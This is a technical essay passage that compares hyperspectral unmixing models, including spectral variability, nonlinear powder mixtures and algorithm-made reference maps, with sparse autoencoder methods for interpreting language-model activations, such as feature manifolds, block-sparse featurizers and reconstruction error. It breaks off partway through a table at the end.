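They tested the penalties on a simulated scene of vegetation, dirt and water with 30 spectra per material. The root-mean-square abundance error was 0.065 for fully constrained least squares with fixed spectra, 0.055 for the group lasso, and 0.032 for the best penalty of the second kind. On the Jasper Ridge image the errors were 0.152, 0.156 and 0.113, and no method mapped the road well. These are best cases, because Bhusal and colleagues tuned every method to minimize its error against the reference map, which an analyst with a new image doesn't have. On Samson the fixed-spectrum method's error was 0.521. Assigning one third to each of the three materials in every pixel would give an error of at most 0.471, so something other than ordinary variability, perhaps a wrong endmember, must have raised the fixed-spectrum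 method's error.

For the real images, the researchers built the bundles by running endmember extraction on random subsets of the pixels and, where necessary, clustering the results into materials. Such extraction usually needs pure pixels in the subsets, and the clustering assumes that spectra of one material resemble each other more than they resemble spectra of other materials. The dry grass is 13.1° from soil and 13.6° from green grass, so clustering by spectral angle could put it in the soil bundle.

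### Adjusting the spectrum in each pixel

Other methods keep one reference spectrum per material and let it vary by a formula. The scaled model, x = sEa, gives each pixel one brightness factor, s. An analyst can fit it by dropping the sum-to-one constraint, taking the sum of the resulting code as s, and dividing the code by s. For the half-lit soil, the code is 0.5 soil and no grass, so s is 0.5 and the soil abundance is 100%.

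Slope and shade can affect materials in the same pixel differently. The extended linear mixing model therefore gives each material its own factor in each pixel:

x = s₁a₁e₁ + s₂a₂e₂ + … + sᵣaᵣeᵣ + n.

This makes the abundances much less identifiable, because the pixel determines only the products sₗaₗ. Suppose they are 0.3 for soil and 0.7 for grass. If every factor may lie between 0.5 and 1.5, soil could cover anything from 20% to 53% of the pixel, and more bands would not narrow the range. The estimate therefore depends on further assumptions, such as that neighbouring pixels are similar, and on where the algorithm starts.

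Haijen and colleagues showed how much the starting point matters. They mixed spectra of asphalt, brick and cardboard into noise-free scenes of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness factors between 0.5 and 1.5. They also proposed a two-step model as a compromise, with one factor per material for the whole scene and one per pixel. It has 10,003 factors for these scenes, compared with 30,000 in the extended model. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the abundances.

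| | Scene with two-step scaling | Scene with a factor for every material in every pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed spectra | 0.219 | 0.151 |
| Scaled model | 0.092 | 0.074 |
| Extended model, started from the scaled model's result | 0.091 | 0.074 |
| Extended model, started from equal abundances | 0.260 | 0.231 |
| Two-step model | 0.014 | 0.069 |

The extended model can describe both scenes exactly, but it did worse than using fixed spectra when it started from equal abundances. When it started from the better initial values, it hardly improved on them.

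The two-step model, like the spectral-angle loss, does not determine the materials' relative brightness. Its low error in the first scene must therefore come partly from the limits on the factors, or from which of many equally good fits the solver happened to reach.

Brightness factors can't turn green grass into dry grass, because the direction of the spectrum changes. The perturbed linear mixing model handles this by adding a deviation dₗ to each endmember in each pixel:

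x = a₁(e₁ + d₁) + a₂(e₂ + d₂) + … + aᵣ(eᵣ + dᵣ) + n.

Without a limit on the deviations, this model does not constrain the abundances, because for any abundances we choose, some set of deviations reproduces the pixel exactly. The smallest such set has a total length of ‖x − Ea‖/‖a‖. The method therefore has to penalize or bound the deviations. For the dry grass pixel, the correct answer requires a deviation of length 0.12, while the wrong answer, half soil and half green grass, requires none, so a penalty on deviations selects the wrong answer.

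Brezini, Deville and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspectral Unmixing using a Structured Linear Mixing Model with Additive Spectral Variability*, bound the deviation separately in each band. They compared models on a scene of solar panels, roof tiles and grass simulated from spectra measured on the ground. At the lowest noise level, starting from VCA endmembers, the abundance error was 0.099 for the more accurate of their two algorithms and 0.105 for the extended model. When both started from the averages of image-based bundles, the errors fell to 0.086 and 0.088, so the starting point made more difference than the choice between these two models. The perturbed model's error was about 0.37 with the VCA start, although its spectra were nearly as accurate as the extended model's. Its settings may not have suited the scene, since the researchers fixed them in advance but considered nine values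 for their own penalties.

On an image of a stadium in Houston, a model with a separate factor for every band, material and pixel had the lowest reconstruction error. With 144 bands and four materials, it used 576 factors to describe the 144 measurements in each pixel. Its average error was 0.10°, compared with 1.5° for the better of the new algorithms, but its maps separated asphalt from concrete less clearly. Brezini and colleagues warn that wrong spectra and wrong abundances can still multiply to a good reconstruction.

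### Features that change direction

Changes in brightness, the simpler half of this problem, are not a problem for SAEs. They break a sum-to-one model, and the scaled model handles them by dropping that constraint. SAEs never had the constraint, so if a feature doubles in strength, an SAE can double the entry in its code. Only changes of direction, like that of the drying grass, pose the same problem in a network.

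The circle of months and the days of the week both seem to be exceptions to the picture of one fixed direction per feature. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) filled sentence templates with different values of one concept and examined the activations in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. The days of the week form a loop. Colours form a curved surface on which hue runs around a circle and lightness varies across it. Researchers call such curved, low-dimensional shapes feature manifolds.

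Counts may lie on curves too. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) cites a finding by Gurnee and colleagues that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character counts along a curve, and that some of its attention heads transform the curve to compute the distance to the end of a line. Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They averaged the activations for each value of a quantity, then counted how many perpendicular directions they needed to explain 90% of the variance among the averages. One direction was enough for the nesting depth of brackets and for the column of a table. Indentation in Python code needed two or three. The order of magnitude of a number needed four or five, and the magnitudes had no clear order along them.

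The result for brackets is weaker than the 90% figure suggests. In Gemma-2-2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 pointed in nearly the same direction, and depth 0 pointed elsewhere. One outlier and a tight cluster also lie close to a line, so that figure could mostly reflect whether the model is inside any bracket at all. A linear probe for depth was right at least 99% of the time on training data but only 53% to 57% on new data.

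### How SAE atoms tile a manifold

An SAE can represent a circle in more than one way. Suppose the seven weekdays lie at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, in the plane of two perpendicular directions w₁ and w₂. Codes can't be negative, so an SAE that uses these two axes needs four atoms, w₁, −w₁, w₂ and −w₂. The entries in a weekday's code then add up to 1.27 on average. If each weekday has its own atom instead, they always add up to 1, and the reconstruction is equally exact. As with absorption, the sparsity penalty favours the code with fewer active atoms, even if the network uses the circle as one object. The result looks like a bundle, in which several fixed vectors represent one thing that varies.

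Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling. They distinguish it from capture, in which a small fixed group of atoms is active for every point on the manifold and spans the space the manifold occupies. On synthetic data made of sums of known manifolds, TopK SAEs came closest to capture when the number of active atoms was about right. With too few, unrelated manifolds shared atoms, and with too many, the representation was spread across redundant ones.

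They then trained five SAE designs on Llama-3.1-8B and analysed the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each known manifold, they selected atoms one at a time, each time adding the atom that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance stopped rising only when the group had many more atoms than the manifold had dimensions, which puts these SAEs in the diluted regime. On the manifold for years, some atoms responded to the last digit, and so were active for one year in every ten, while others carried information about the decade. On the manifold for weekdays, different atoms responded to different days.

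Such a group contains more information than any of its members, and a different kind from a bundle. An analyst who maps grass usually adds up the green and dry spectra and ignores which one was present. For weekdays, the position on the circle matters because it determines whether the text is about Monday or Thursday.

### Many local regions

If one set of global directions fits curved manifolds badly, a model could describe each part of activation space separately. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, do this with a mixture of factor analyzers, a statistical model from the 1990s. An activation in region k has the form

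h = μₖ + Wₖy + ε,

where μₖ is the centre of the region, the columns of Wₖ are its main directions of variation, y holds the activation's coordinates along them, and ε is noise. Training fits all the regions together by maximizing the probability of the data. The researchers fitted 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions with ten directions each, at two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Llama-3.1-8B, using 100 million activations per model.

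Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, while others covered a broad theme such as film genres. The share of narrow regions grew with the number of regions, but in Llama most were broad even at 32,000. To see whether concepts extend over several regions, Shafran and colleagues had a language model compare each of 670 regions from the 8,000-region models with its three nearest neighbours. At least one neighbour shared the theme in 61% of cases, and all three did in 20%, so the regions also tile manifolds, but with larger tiles. A collection of emotions, for example, covered several adjacent regions.

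They also tested whether the parts control the model's behaviour. In one benchmark, a method must find the part of an activation that carries a fact about a place, such as its continent. Replacing that part should change the model's answer about the continent and leave other facts alone. On Gemma-2-2B, parts selected from the regions scored 85.7, those selected from an SAE scored 71.7, and a strong supervised method scored 84.2. For the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question, the scores were 80.2, 64.9 and 92.0. Using only the region centres, the region method kept its score on continents, but its multiple-choice score fell from 80 to 39. So the model's knowledge of the place depended mainly on which region the activation was in, while the answer's position depended on variation inside regions.

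Another of their comparisons needs more caution. Weighted by length, 96% of the region method's parts were interpretable, compared with 29% for SAEs. But the region method splits an activation into only two parts, a centre and an offset. The researchers also judged offsets by whether nearby activations shared a concept, but judged SAE atoms by whether an existing automatic description matched the context.

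For any activation, the probabilities of the regions are non-negative and sum to 1, like abundances. But the model assumes that each activation comes from exactly one region, so the probabilities measure uncertainty about which region that is, rather than shares of a mixture. The equivalent in remote sensing would be classification with variable classes, which has no mixed pixels. If a text can have any of 100 topics in any of 100 languages, and each topic and language adds its own direction, an SAE can describe all the combinations with 200 atoms. One region per combination would take 10,000 regions, though the ten directions inside each region can capture some of the variation and reduce that number. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested the method on synthetic activations that were sums of several manifolds. In its published form, the method broke the manifolds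 up or collapsed them.

### Bundles as a template

*Structuring Sparsity* proposes block-sparse featurizers, which come close to bundles with group penalties. The dictionary consists of blocks D₁, …, D_G, each with a few atoms, and one version minimizes

‖h − (D₁z₁ + … + D_G z_G)‖² + λ(‖z₁‖ + … + ‖z_G‖),

where z_g is now the list of weights for block g. This is the group lasso that failed on the dry grass pixel. It works better here because the code has no fixed total, so using fewer blocks really does lower the penalty. In this respect the template suits networks better than the pixels that researchers designed it for.

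A block can represent more than a bundle can. A bundle holds observed spectra, and the abundances confine every mixture to the region between them. The weights in a block can be negative, so the block represents a whole subspace, including the middle of the weekday circle and points far outside it. Rotating the atoms within that subspace and adjusting the weights to match changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty, so the individual atoms have no meaning of their own and only the subspace can be identifiable.

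Fel and colleagues found that, on their synthetic manifolds, the best-matching block explained 93% to 97% of the variance in a manifold's contribution, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) ran a test that appears harder in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*. It used 128 features in 128 dimensions, with four features active at a time. Half the features were straight and half were curved. They also tried grouping an SAE's atoms after training, using statistics on when the atoms are active. The table shows the average fraction of variance explained.

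| | Features active independently | Features correlated |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single atoms | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, atoms grouped afterwards (better of two methods) | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping during training did better and wasn't misled by correlations. But when no single block captured a feature, it was often split between two nearly perpendicular blocks, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. Each feature fit into one block in at least one of ten runs, so the data allowed a single-block solution that training sometimes failed to find. A new selection rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90 on correlated data. Training also made the opposite error, putting up to three unrelated straight features in one block. In real vision networks, most features were spread over several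 blocks.

Block size is one source of such errors. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds a penalty that lets each block's effective dimension adapt to the feature. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) uses annotated objects in images to guide which atoms form a group, which brings it closer to a labelled library.

### Evidence that atoms belong together

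Researchers can't check a group of atoms by visiting a site, as they could with green and dry grass, so the evidence has to come from the network and its data.

Similar directions are poor evidence that atoms belong to the same group. In a small test, Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on nine atoms they had already matched to colours, weekdays and temperature. Cosine similarity between atoms failed to recover the three groups, which makes sense because atoms that span a plane can be perpendicular. Conditional co-activation, the chance that one atom is active given that another is, worked better. An Ising model, borrowed from physics, did too. It estimates how strongly two atoms tend to activate together or exclude each other, after accounting for the other atoms. Exclusion matters because atoms for Monday and Tuesday are rarely active on the same token.

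These statistics have limits even with more atoms. Two concepts can appear together because people often write about both, even if they don't share a manifold. Exclusion is hard to detect for rare atoms. If two unrelated atoms are each active on one token in 10,000, they should coincide about once in 100 million tokens, so finding no coincidences is weak evidence of exclusion until the sample is several times larger than that.

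Agreement between training runs could help. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that SAEs may be unstable partly because a manifold has many equally good tilings. If so, the subspaces spanned by matching groups should agree between runs much better than individual atoms do. The runs would need different starting points, for the reasons the archetypal SAE illustrated.

Interventions would give stronger evidence. In one example, Bhalla and colleagues moved activations from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, and the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. Two unrelated directions could produce the same effect. Moving activations from Wednesday to Friday would be more informative. If the days are evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Wednesday to Friday lies exactly in Thursday's direction, at 62% of the circle's radius. The probability of Thursday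 should then rise in the middle of the path. Unrelated directions would give no reason to expect this rise. The test couldn't distinguish one two-dimensional feature from seven one-dimensional features that share a plane, but either would justify treating the atoms as a group. Researchers should run the same test on random groups with the same number of atoms, and on days left out when choosing the group.

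## Mixtures that do not add: mineral powders

Dry grass and shaded soil have altered spectra, but their light still adds up in proportion to the area they cover. The light no longer adds up this way when it interacts with several materials before reaching the sensor. *Looking into a Pixel by Nonlinear Unmixing* (Tang and Qi, 2026) gives two common cases: forests, where light travels back and forth between the canopy and the ground, and finely mixed grains of sand or mineral powder, which researchers call an intimate mixture.

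### Counting the bounces

If soil reflects 40% of the light in some band and grass reflects 50%, light that meets both keeps 20%. The bilinear model adds such double reflections to the linear model. Zhao, Chen and He (2019), in *A laboratory-created dataset with ground-truth for hyperspectral unmixing evaluation*, write it as

x = Ea + (sum over all pairs i < j of βᵢβⱼ (eᵢ ⊙ eⱼ)) + n,

where ⊙ multiplies two spectra band by band. Versions of the model differ in how they tie the β's to the abundances. Suppose a pixel is half soil and half grass, and the weight of the pair is the product of their abundances, 0.25. With the usual spectra, the linear part is (0.15, 0.2, 0.45) and the double reflections add 0.25 × (0.02, 0.03, 0.2) = (0.005, 0.0075, 0.05). Most of the extra light is in the third band, where both materials are bright. Linear unmixing of this pixel gives 45% soil.

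The multilinear model allows any number of bounces. As Fang, Zhu and Chen explain in *Hyperspecral Unmixing based on Multilinear Mixing Model using Convolutional Autoencoders*, a photon meets each material with a probability equal to its abundance. After every meeting it goes on to another with probability P, or escapes to the sensor with probability 1 − P. If y = Ea is the linear mixture, light that escapes after k meetings contributes (1 − P)Pᵏ⁻¹yᵏ in each band, and adding up all the contributions gives

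x = (1 − P)y / (1 − Py).

Setting P to zero gives the linear model again. The model needs only one extra unknown per pixel.

### Why dark grains win

Dark grains darken a powder more than their share of its volume would suggest, because a photon that bounces many times will probably hit one that absorbs it. Hapke's model, the best-known treatment of powders, converts each mineral's reflectance into an albedo, the probability that a single grain scatters a photon instead of absorbing it. The albedos mix linearly, and the model converts the result back to reflectance.

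The Kubelka–Munk transform, which is used for paints and powders, applies the same idea with a simpler formula:

f(R) = (1 − R)² / (2R).

For a thick layer with reflectance R, f is the ratio of absorption to scattering. If two powders scatter light equally strongly, their absorption adds in proportion to volume, so f mixes linearly. A dark powder with a reflectance of 0.1 has an f of 4.05, and a bright one with a reflectance of 0.9 has an f of 0.0056. An equal mixture has an f of 2.03, which gives a reflectance of about 0.17. The linear model predicts 0.5, so linear unmixing of 0.17 gives an estimate of only 9% bright powder. Hapke's formula gives a similar result. For light that arrives and leaves vertically, the equal mixture has a reflectance of 0.20, and linear unmixing gives an estimate of 13% bright powder.

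The models that count bounces describe this mixture poorly. Double reflections with positive weights only add light, but this mixture is darker than the linear model predicts. The multilinear model gives 0.17 if P is about 0.8, but it needs P = 0 for each pure powder, even though the grains in a pure powder are just as close together.

The Kubelka–Munk transform also fails if the powders scatter differently. Suppose the bright powder scatters three times as strongly, perhaps because its grains are finer. The equal mixture then has a reflectance of 0.27, and an analyst who assumes equal scattering calculates that it is 75% bright powder. If the ratio of three holds in every band, this wrong answer fits them all perfectly, so the analyst can't detect the error from the spectrum.

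### Five clays in known proportions

Koirala, Rasti and colleagues (2023), in *A Multisensor Hyperspectral Benchmark Dataset For Unmixing of Intimate Mixtures*, made powder mixtures for testing such models. They used kaolin, roof clay, red clay, "mixed clay" and calcium hydroxide, all sieved to grains smaller than 200 micrometres. They combined two to five powders at a time in every possible proportion, in steps of one seventh by mass. This produced 60 mixtures of two components, 150 of three, 100 of four and 15 of five. They calculated the volume fractions from measured densities and recorded the samples with thirteen sensors, at wavelengths from 350 to 15,385 nanometres.

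Visible and near-infrared light penetrates clay by less than a millimetre, so the known proportions are a fair reference only if the surface has the same composition as the rest of the sample. The researchers checked this with X-ray fluorescence, which measures chemical elements to a similar depth. To correct a bias in the instrument, they ran fully constrained least squares on the element concentrations. The resulting aluminium content agreed closely with the known values in the binary mixtures they plotted. Linear unmixing works on element concentrations because those of a mixture are a weighted average of those of its components. It failed on the reflectances of the same powders, as did Hapke's model. Both methods assigned zero to one component in many three-component mixtures.

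In *A Critical Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Unmixing for Intimate Mixtures*, Koirala, Das and colleagues then ran three linear and five nonlinear methods on the data from four of the sensors. Each method received the 325 mixtures and the five pure powders without labels showing which was which. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the abundances in percentage points.

| | AisaFenix camera | ASD spectrometer | PSR-3500 spectrometer | sCMOS camera |
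|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: VCA and constrained least squares | 19.3 | 21.3 | 18.1 | 29.3 |
| Linear: NMF-QMV | 22.1 | 21.4 | 14.6 | 17.4 |
| Linear: MiSiCNet, a neural network | 28.9 | 27.3 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Nonlinear: multilinear | 19.0 | 12.6 | 17.9 | 32.3 |
| Nonlinear: Hapke | 21.1 | 33.5 | 18.7 | 29.1 |
| Nonlinear: PPNM, a polynomial model | 22.8 | 33.1 | 20.3 | 22.6 |
| Nonlinear: MAC-U, an autoencoder based on PPNM | 20.5 | 12.7 | 19.0 | 20.5 |
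| Nonlinear: LR-NTF, a tensor factorization | 57.0 | 30.1 | 39.4 | 34.0 |

These errors are large. Guessing 20% of each powder for every sample would give an error of about 21 points, and fewer than half of the 32 scores are better than that.

A nonlinear method, the multilinear model, was best on two sensors, and a linear one, NMF-QMV, was best on the other two. The fairest test of the mixing model compares methods that share the endmembers from VCA. Among these, the multilinear model clearly beat constrained least squares on one sensor, was almost level with it on two and did worse on the fourth. Hapke's model, the only one designed for powders, never did noticeably better than constrained least squares and was 12 points worse on the ASD data. The table shows that existing specialized nonlinear methods are unreliable on these powders. The abstract's conclusion that accurate estimates need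 such methods may be true, but the table doesn't establish it.

One reason is that Hapke's model assumes roughly spherical grains that are larger than the wavelength and scatter light equally in all directions, and the clays violate these assumptions. Most natural grains aren't spherical, and they range from a few micrometres to a few hundred. When Zhao and colleagues tried the model on quartz sand sieved to a nearly uniform 0.3 millimetres, it did better than linear unmixing on 12 of 14 mixtures.

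Another is brightness, because the samples differed in height by a few millimetres and the handheld sensors were only centimetres away. At a distance of 5 centimetres, a surface 2 millimetres lower looks 7.5% darker. In the Kubelka–Munk example, that alone would lower the estimated share of bright powder from 50% to 44%. In their dataset paper, Koirala and colleagues therefore call for methods that handle nonlinearity and variability together.

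The powders also resemble one another. X-ray measurements show that mixed clay has nearly the same mineral content as a blend of 41% kaolin and 59% red clay. Both contain 39% kaolinite, and their silicon dioxide contents are 56% and 58%. The spectrum of mixed clay is still distinct, but unmixing with a slightly wrong mixing model could probably substitute one for the other with little increase in fitting error.

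NMF-QMV did well even though its endmembers were 4° to 8° off, compared with at most about 2° for VCA. Wrong endmembers may have partly compensated for the wrong mixing model. In the two-powder example, linear unmixing would give the correct 50% if the bright endmember had a reflectance of 0.24 instead of 0.9.

### What SAEs leave out

SAEs leave a large remainder too. In the fitted curve for Gemma 2 9B mentioned earlier, the unexplained variance levels off at about 19%, however large the dictionary. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this remainder in public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map from the activation h to the error h − ĥ on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. It explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, typically about half. A linear fit to the squared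 length of the error explained 70% to 95% of the variance in that length. Larger and smaller SAEs reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly.

If the dictionary lacks feature j, the error contains fⱼwⱼ, and a linear readout can estimate fⱼ from the activation. Engels and colleagues found that the linearly predictable part of the error shrank as the dictionary grew. In middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant when the number of active atoms stayed roughly constant. They also trained a separate SAE on each part. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its atoms were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer missing features, but are too small to show that it contains none.

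"Nonlinear" here describes the regression and is weak evidence about the features. Suppose a layer has one dimension and one feature, whose strength is uniform between 0 and 1, and an SAE reconstructs it perfectly above 0.5 and returns zero below. The feature is linear, yet a linear fit explains only 20% of the error. Superposition has a similar effect. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) defines a feature as in nonlinear superposition if no linear decoder can recover it accurately. If the dictionary lacks such a feature, part of the resulting error counts as nonlinear, even though the feature adds to the activation like any other.

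Later work supports several explanations for the remainder. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general SAEs for Gemma 2 9B with SAEs trained only on clinical text. The clinical SAEs left a smaller error, and less of it was linearly predictable, as we would expect if part of the linear error comes from features that a general dictionary has no room for. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that some features are active on a large share of tokens, which makes them a poor fit for a method that assumes features are rarely active. SAEs may also use many atoms on the curved features described in the previous section, leaving fewer for rare features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) examines this possibility.

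The usual measure, the share of total variance explained, can also hide the size of the remainder. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models because of a few extremely large activation values. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well can score almost perfectly even if it reconstructs the rest poorly. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Across the models they tested, this unexplained share ranged from 12% to 33%.

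Delisle and Tan then removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards. This reduced the error in the other directions by 34% for Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% for the other models. So the dominant direction hides this error in all the models but causes much of it only in Qwen-2.5-7B.

### Shape, interaction and encoder failure

A remainder can have at least three causes that call for different remedies. A feature may have a nonlinear shape, like the weekday circle. Its contribution then follows a curve γ(t) as the feature's value t changes, but it still adds to the contributions of other features:

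h = γ₁(t₁) + γ₂(t₂).

Or features may interact, so that a term appears only when both are present:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₁f₂w₁₂.

Finally, the activation may be an exact sum of the dictionary's atoms and the encoder may still choose the wrong code.

The encoder is the easiest to test. Engels and colleagues replaced it with a solver that used the same dictionary and number of active atoms. The unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed, so the amortization gap is a small part of the problem for these SAEs.

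To test for interactions, a researcher can compare four inputs that contain both properties, either one, or neither. The quantity

h(both) − h(only 1) − h(only 2) + h(neither)

is zero if the contributions add, whatever their shapes. The experiment with the elephant and the pink ball was a rough version of this test. To find a feature's shape, a researcher can vary one property with everything else fixed, and count the dimensions that the path of activations occupies.

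Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, built interactions into the decoder. Their example is "Starbucks", whose meaning isn't the sum of "star" and "coffee". The encoder is that of an ordinary SAE, but the decoder adds terms for products of two and three entries of the code:

ĥ = c + Az + λ₂B(z ⊗ z) + λ₃Γ(z ⊗ z ⊗ z),

where z ⊗ z lists all products of pairs and z ⊗ z ⊗ z all products of triples. With tens of thousands of atoms, B and Γ would be enormous, so the method first projects the code onto a few shared directions, typically 64, and forms the products there. On GPT-2 Small this adds only 3% to the number of parameters.

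Across four language models and three types of SAE, classifiers that used the codes improved their F1 score by about 8% on average. The learned interactions had almost no correlation with how often atoms occur together (r = 0.06), so they aren't simply a record of common pairs. But the reconstruction error was about the same as before. If interactions between pairs caused much of that error, we would expect it to fall, unless 64 directions are too few to capture them.

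An ordinary SAE can also represent an interaction by adding an atom. If both strengths are either 0 or 1, then f₁f₂ is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, so a third atom along w₁₂ reproduces the activation exactly. We can't tell from the reconstruction whether the network combines two features or has a separate one for "Starbucks". Knowing the parts is still useful to someone tracing how the network built the representation.

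### Multiplying bands and multiplying coordinates

The interaction term in the decoder resembles the bilinear model, but it multiplies strengths instead of spectra. In a pixel, the product eᵢ ⊙ eⱼ has a physical meaning because light normally keeps its wavelength when it bounces. When light at 800 nanometres reflects off grass and then soil, the fraction that remains is the product of their reflectances at 800 nanometres, and their reflectances at other wavelengths have no effect.

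The coordinates of the residual stream have no such role. Take two feature directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their coordinate-by-coordinate product is (0, 0), which would mean no interaction. After a 45° rotation, they are (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and their product is (−0.5, 0.5), although their lengths and the angle between them haven't changed. In a transformer with RMSNorm, we could move the scale that RMSNorm applies to each coordinate into the next matrix, then rotate the whole residual stream and adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the network's outputs. A product that changes under this rotation can't describe what the network computes.

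In trained networks, the massive activations that Delisle and Tan studied occur in a few coordinates, so the basis isn't completely arbitrary. That is a reason to examine those coordinates, but it doesn't make the product of two feature directions meaningful. Inside a feed-forward layer, however, the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, and some designs also multiply two vectors neuron by neuron, which makes the coordinate product part of the computation.

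The tensor product avoids the problem by keeping the full table of products uᵢvⱼ of two vectors' coordinates, whereas the coordinate product keeps only the diagonal, where i = j. A rotation rearranges the full table without losing information. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses tensor products to describe sentences as sums of pairs, each joining a role, such as subject, to the word that fills it, such as "actor". Each pair has a fixed vector, so an SAE can represent it with one atom. The paper derives SAE features from this structure.

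### What to borrow without the physics

Even in remote sensing, the analyst often doesn't know which nonlinear model is right. Tang and Qi point out that one scene can contain several kinds of mixing and that a model fitted to one region may fail in another. Their method learns the mixing with neural networks instead of assuming a formula, but it still needs known endmembers, an assumed distribution for the abundances, and a nonlinear mixture that stays similar to the linear one.

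Some theorems recover an unknown nonlinearity from the data. They mostly concern post-nonlinear mixtures, in which every channel m applies its own invertible function to a linear mixture:

xₘ = gₘ(aₘ₁s₁ + … + aₘᵣsᵣ).

The Kubelka–Munk and Hapke models have this form, with known functions. In *Identifiability-Guaranteed Simplex-Structured Post-Nonlinear Mixture Learning via Autoencoder*, Lyu and Fu (2021) assume that the functions are unknown but that the parts sum to one. Because of this constraint, some weighted sum of the channels is the same for every pixel before the distortion, so the pixels lie on a flat sheet. The distortion bends the sheet, and the method fits one invertible function per channel to flatten it again. Lyu and Fu prove that for almost all mixing matrices, smooth functions that flatten the sheet must also undo the distortion, up to a scale and an offset in each channel.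 An ordinary linear method can then unmix the result.

The theorem requires at least three parts, at least as many channels as parts, and at most r(r − 1)/2 channels, where r is the number of parts. The upper limit is easy to meet. For five clays it is 10, and an analyst with 2,151 bands can process them in small groups. The other conditions exclude a superposed layer, which has more features than dimensions and no fixed sum. Belief states do have a fixed sum, and a small group of them could meet the limits on parts and channels. But the theorem also assumes that the distortion acts on each channel separately. A sensor can distort its bands this way, but nothing suggests that a network distorts the coordinates of its residual stream one by one.

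*On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) replaces the fixed sum with the assumption that the mixing is sparse, roughly that each source affects only some of the observed variables. This lets it identify independent sources from more general nonlinear mixtures. This assumption also depends on the coordinates, because a rotation would spread every source over all the observed variables.

*Post-Nonlinear Sparse Component Analysis Using Single-Source Zones and Functional Data Clustering* (2012) is more useful for interpretability because it can allow more sources than sensors. The method relies on stretches of the data in which only one source is active. There, the readings of two sensors plotted against each other follow a curve that carries information about both sensors' distortions. These stretches correspond to pure pixels, which are probably very rare among activations.

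Interpretability researchers can create something similar, however, because they choose the network's inputs. They can vary one property of a text, such as the weekday, and record the path of the activation. They don't need a pure activation, because contributions from the rest of the text stay constant and only shift the path. If the path keeps its shape and orientation when the surrounding text changes, the feature's contribution adds to the others, even if the path is curved. If the shape or orientation changes, the feature interacts with something in the text. This test needs neither a formula for the nonlinearity nor a preferred basis. Its main weakness is that an edit may change more than one property. For example, replacing "Monday" with "Saturday" may also change whether the text seems to be about work.

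## Scoring against labels that an algorithm produced

Koirala and colleagues could measure each method's error because they had weighed the clays before mixing them. Nobody took comparable measurements on the ground for Samson, Jasper Ridge or Urban, three images often used to compare methods. The reference maps for these images are themselves the output of unmixing algorithms.

### Making a map without visiting the scene

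Zhu published 18 sets of reference data for 15 images and explains how to make such data. The analyst first needs endmembers, which in a simple scene such as Samson can be the spectra of pixels that look pure. For Urban, an earlier paper gave the location of an asphalt pixel, and for Cuprite the spectra come from the US Geological Survey library.

The abundances are harder, because nobody can see whether grass covers 30% or 40% of a pixel, and Urban has more than 94,000 pixels. Zhu computes them by least squares, with the endmembers fixed and both constraints enforced. The analyst can also run a more elaborate unmixing algorithm, updating only the abundances. Zhu expects such algorithms to produce very good reference data because they make further assumptions, such as sparse abundances.

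The analyst checks the result by eye against the maps in earlier papers, which published them only as pictures. The result should also fit the analyst's understanding of the scene, and pixels with similar spectra should have similar abundances. If the map fails these checks, the analyst changes the endmembers, the algorithm or its settings and tries again. Zhu sees no need to check endmembers that come from the library, despite the differences between sensors mentioned earlier.

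### What agreement with the map means

Such a map can be broadly right about where the trees and roads are, but a new method's error against it is hard to interpret. If constrained least squares produced the map, running it again with the same endmembers gives an error of zero, whatever is on the ground, and a more accurate method gets a worse score. The dry grass in the earlier example looked exactly like an equal mixture of soil and green grass, so the map would show 50% soil. A method that correctly found no soil there would appear wrong by 50 percentage points.

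The check on similar pixels also favours some methods. Zhu takes the assumption behind it from two unmixing papers, one of them Zhu's own, so the methods in those papers should do well on maps that pass the check.

Taking endmembers from the image also builds in the pure-pixel assumption. Suppose a scene has only three pixels, with 20%, 50% and 80% soil, and the rest is grass. Here are two ways to factorize it:

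| | "Soil" spectrum | "Grass" spectrum | Soil abundances |
|---|---|---|---|
| True materials | (0.20, 0.30, 0.40) | (0.10, 0.10, 0.50) | 20%, 50%, 80% |
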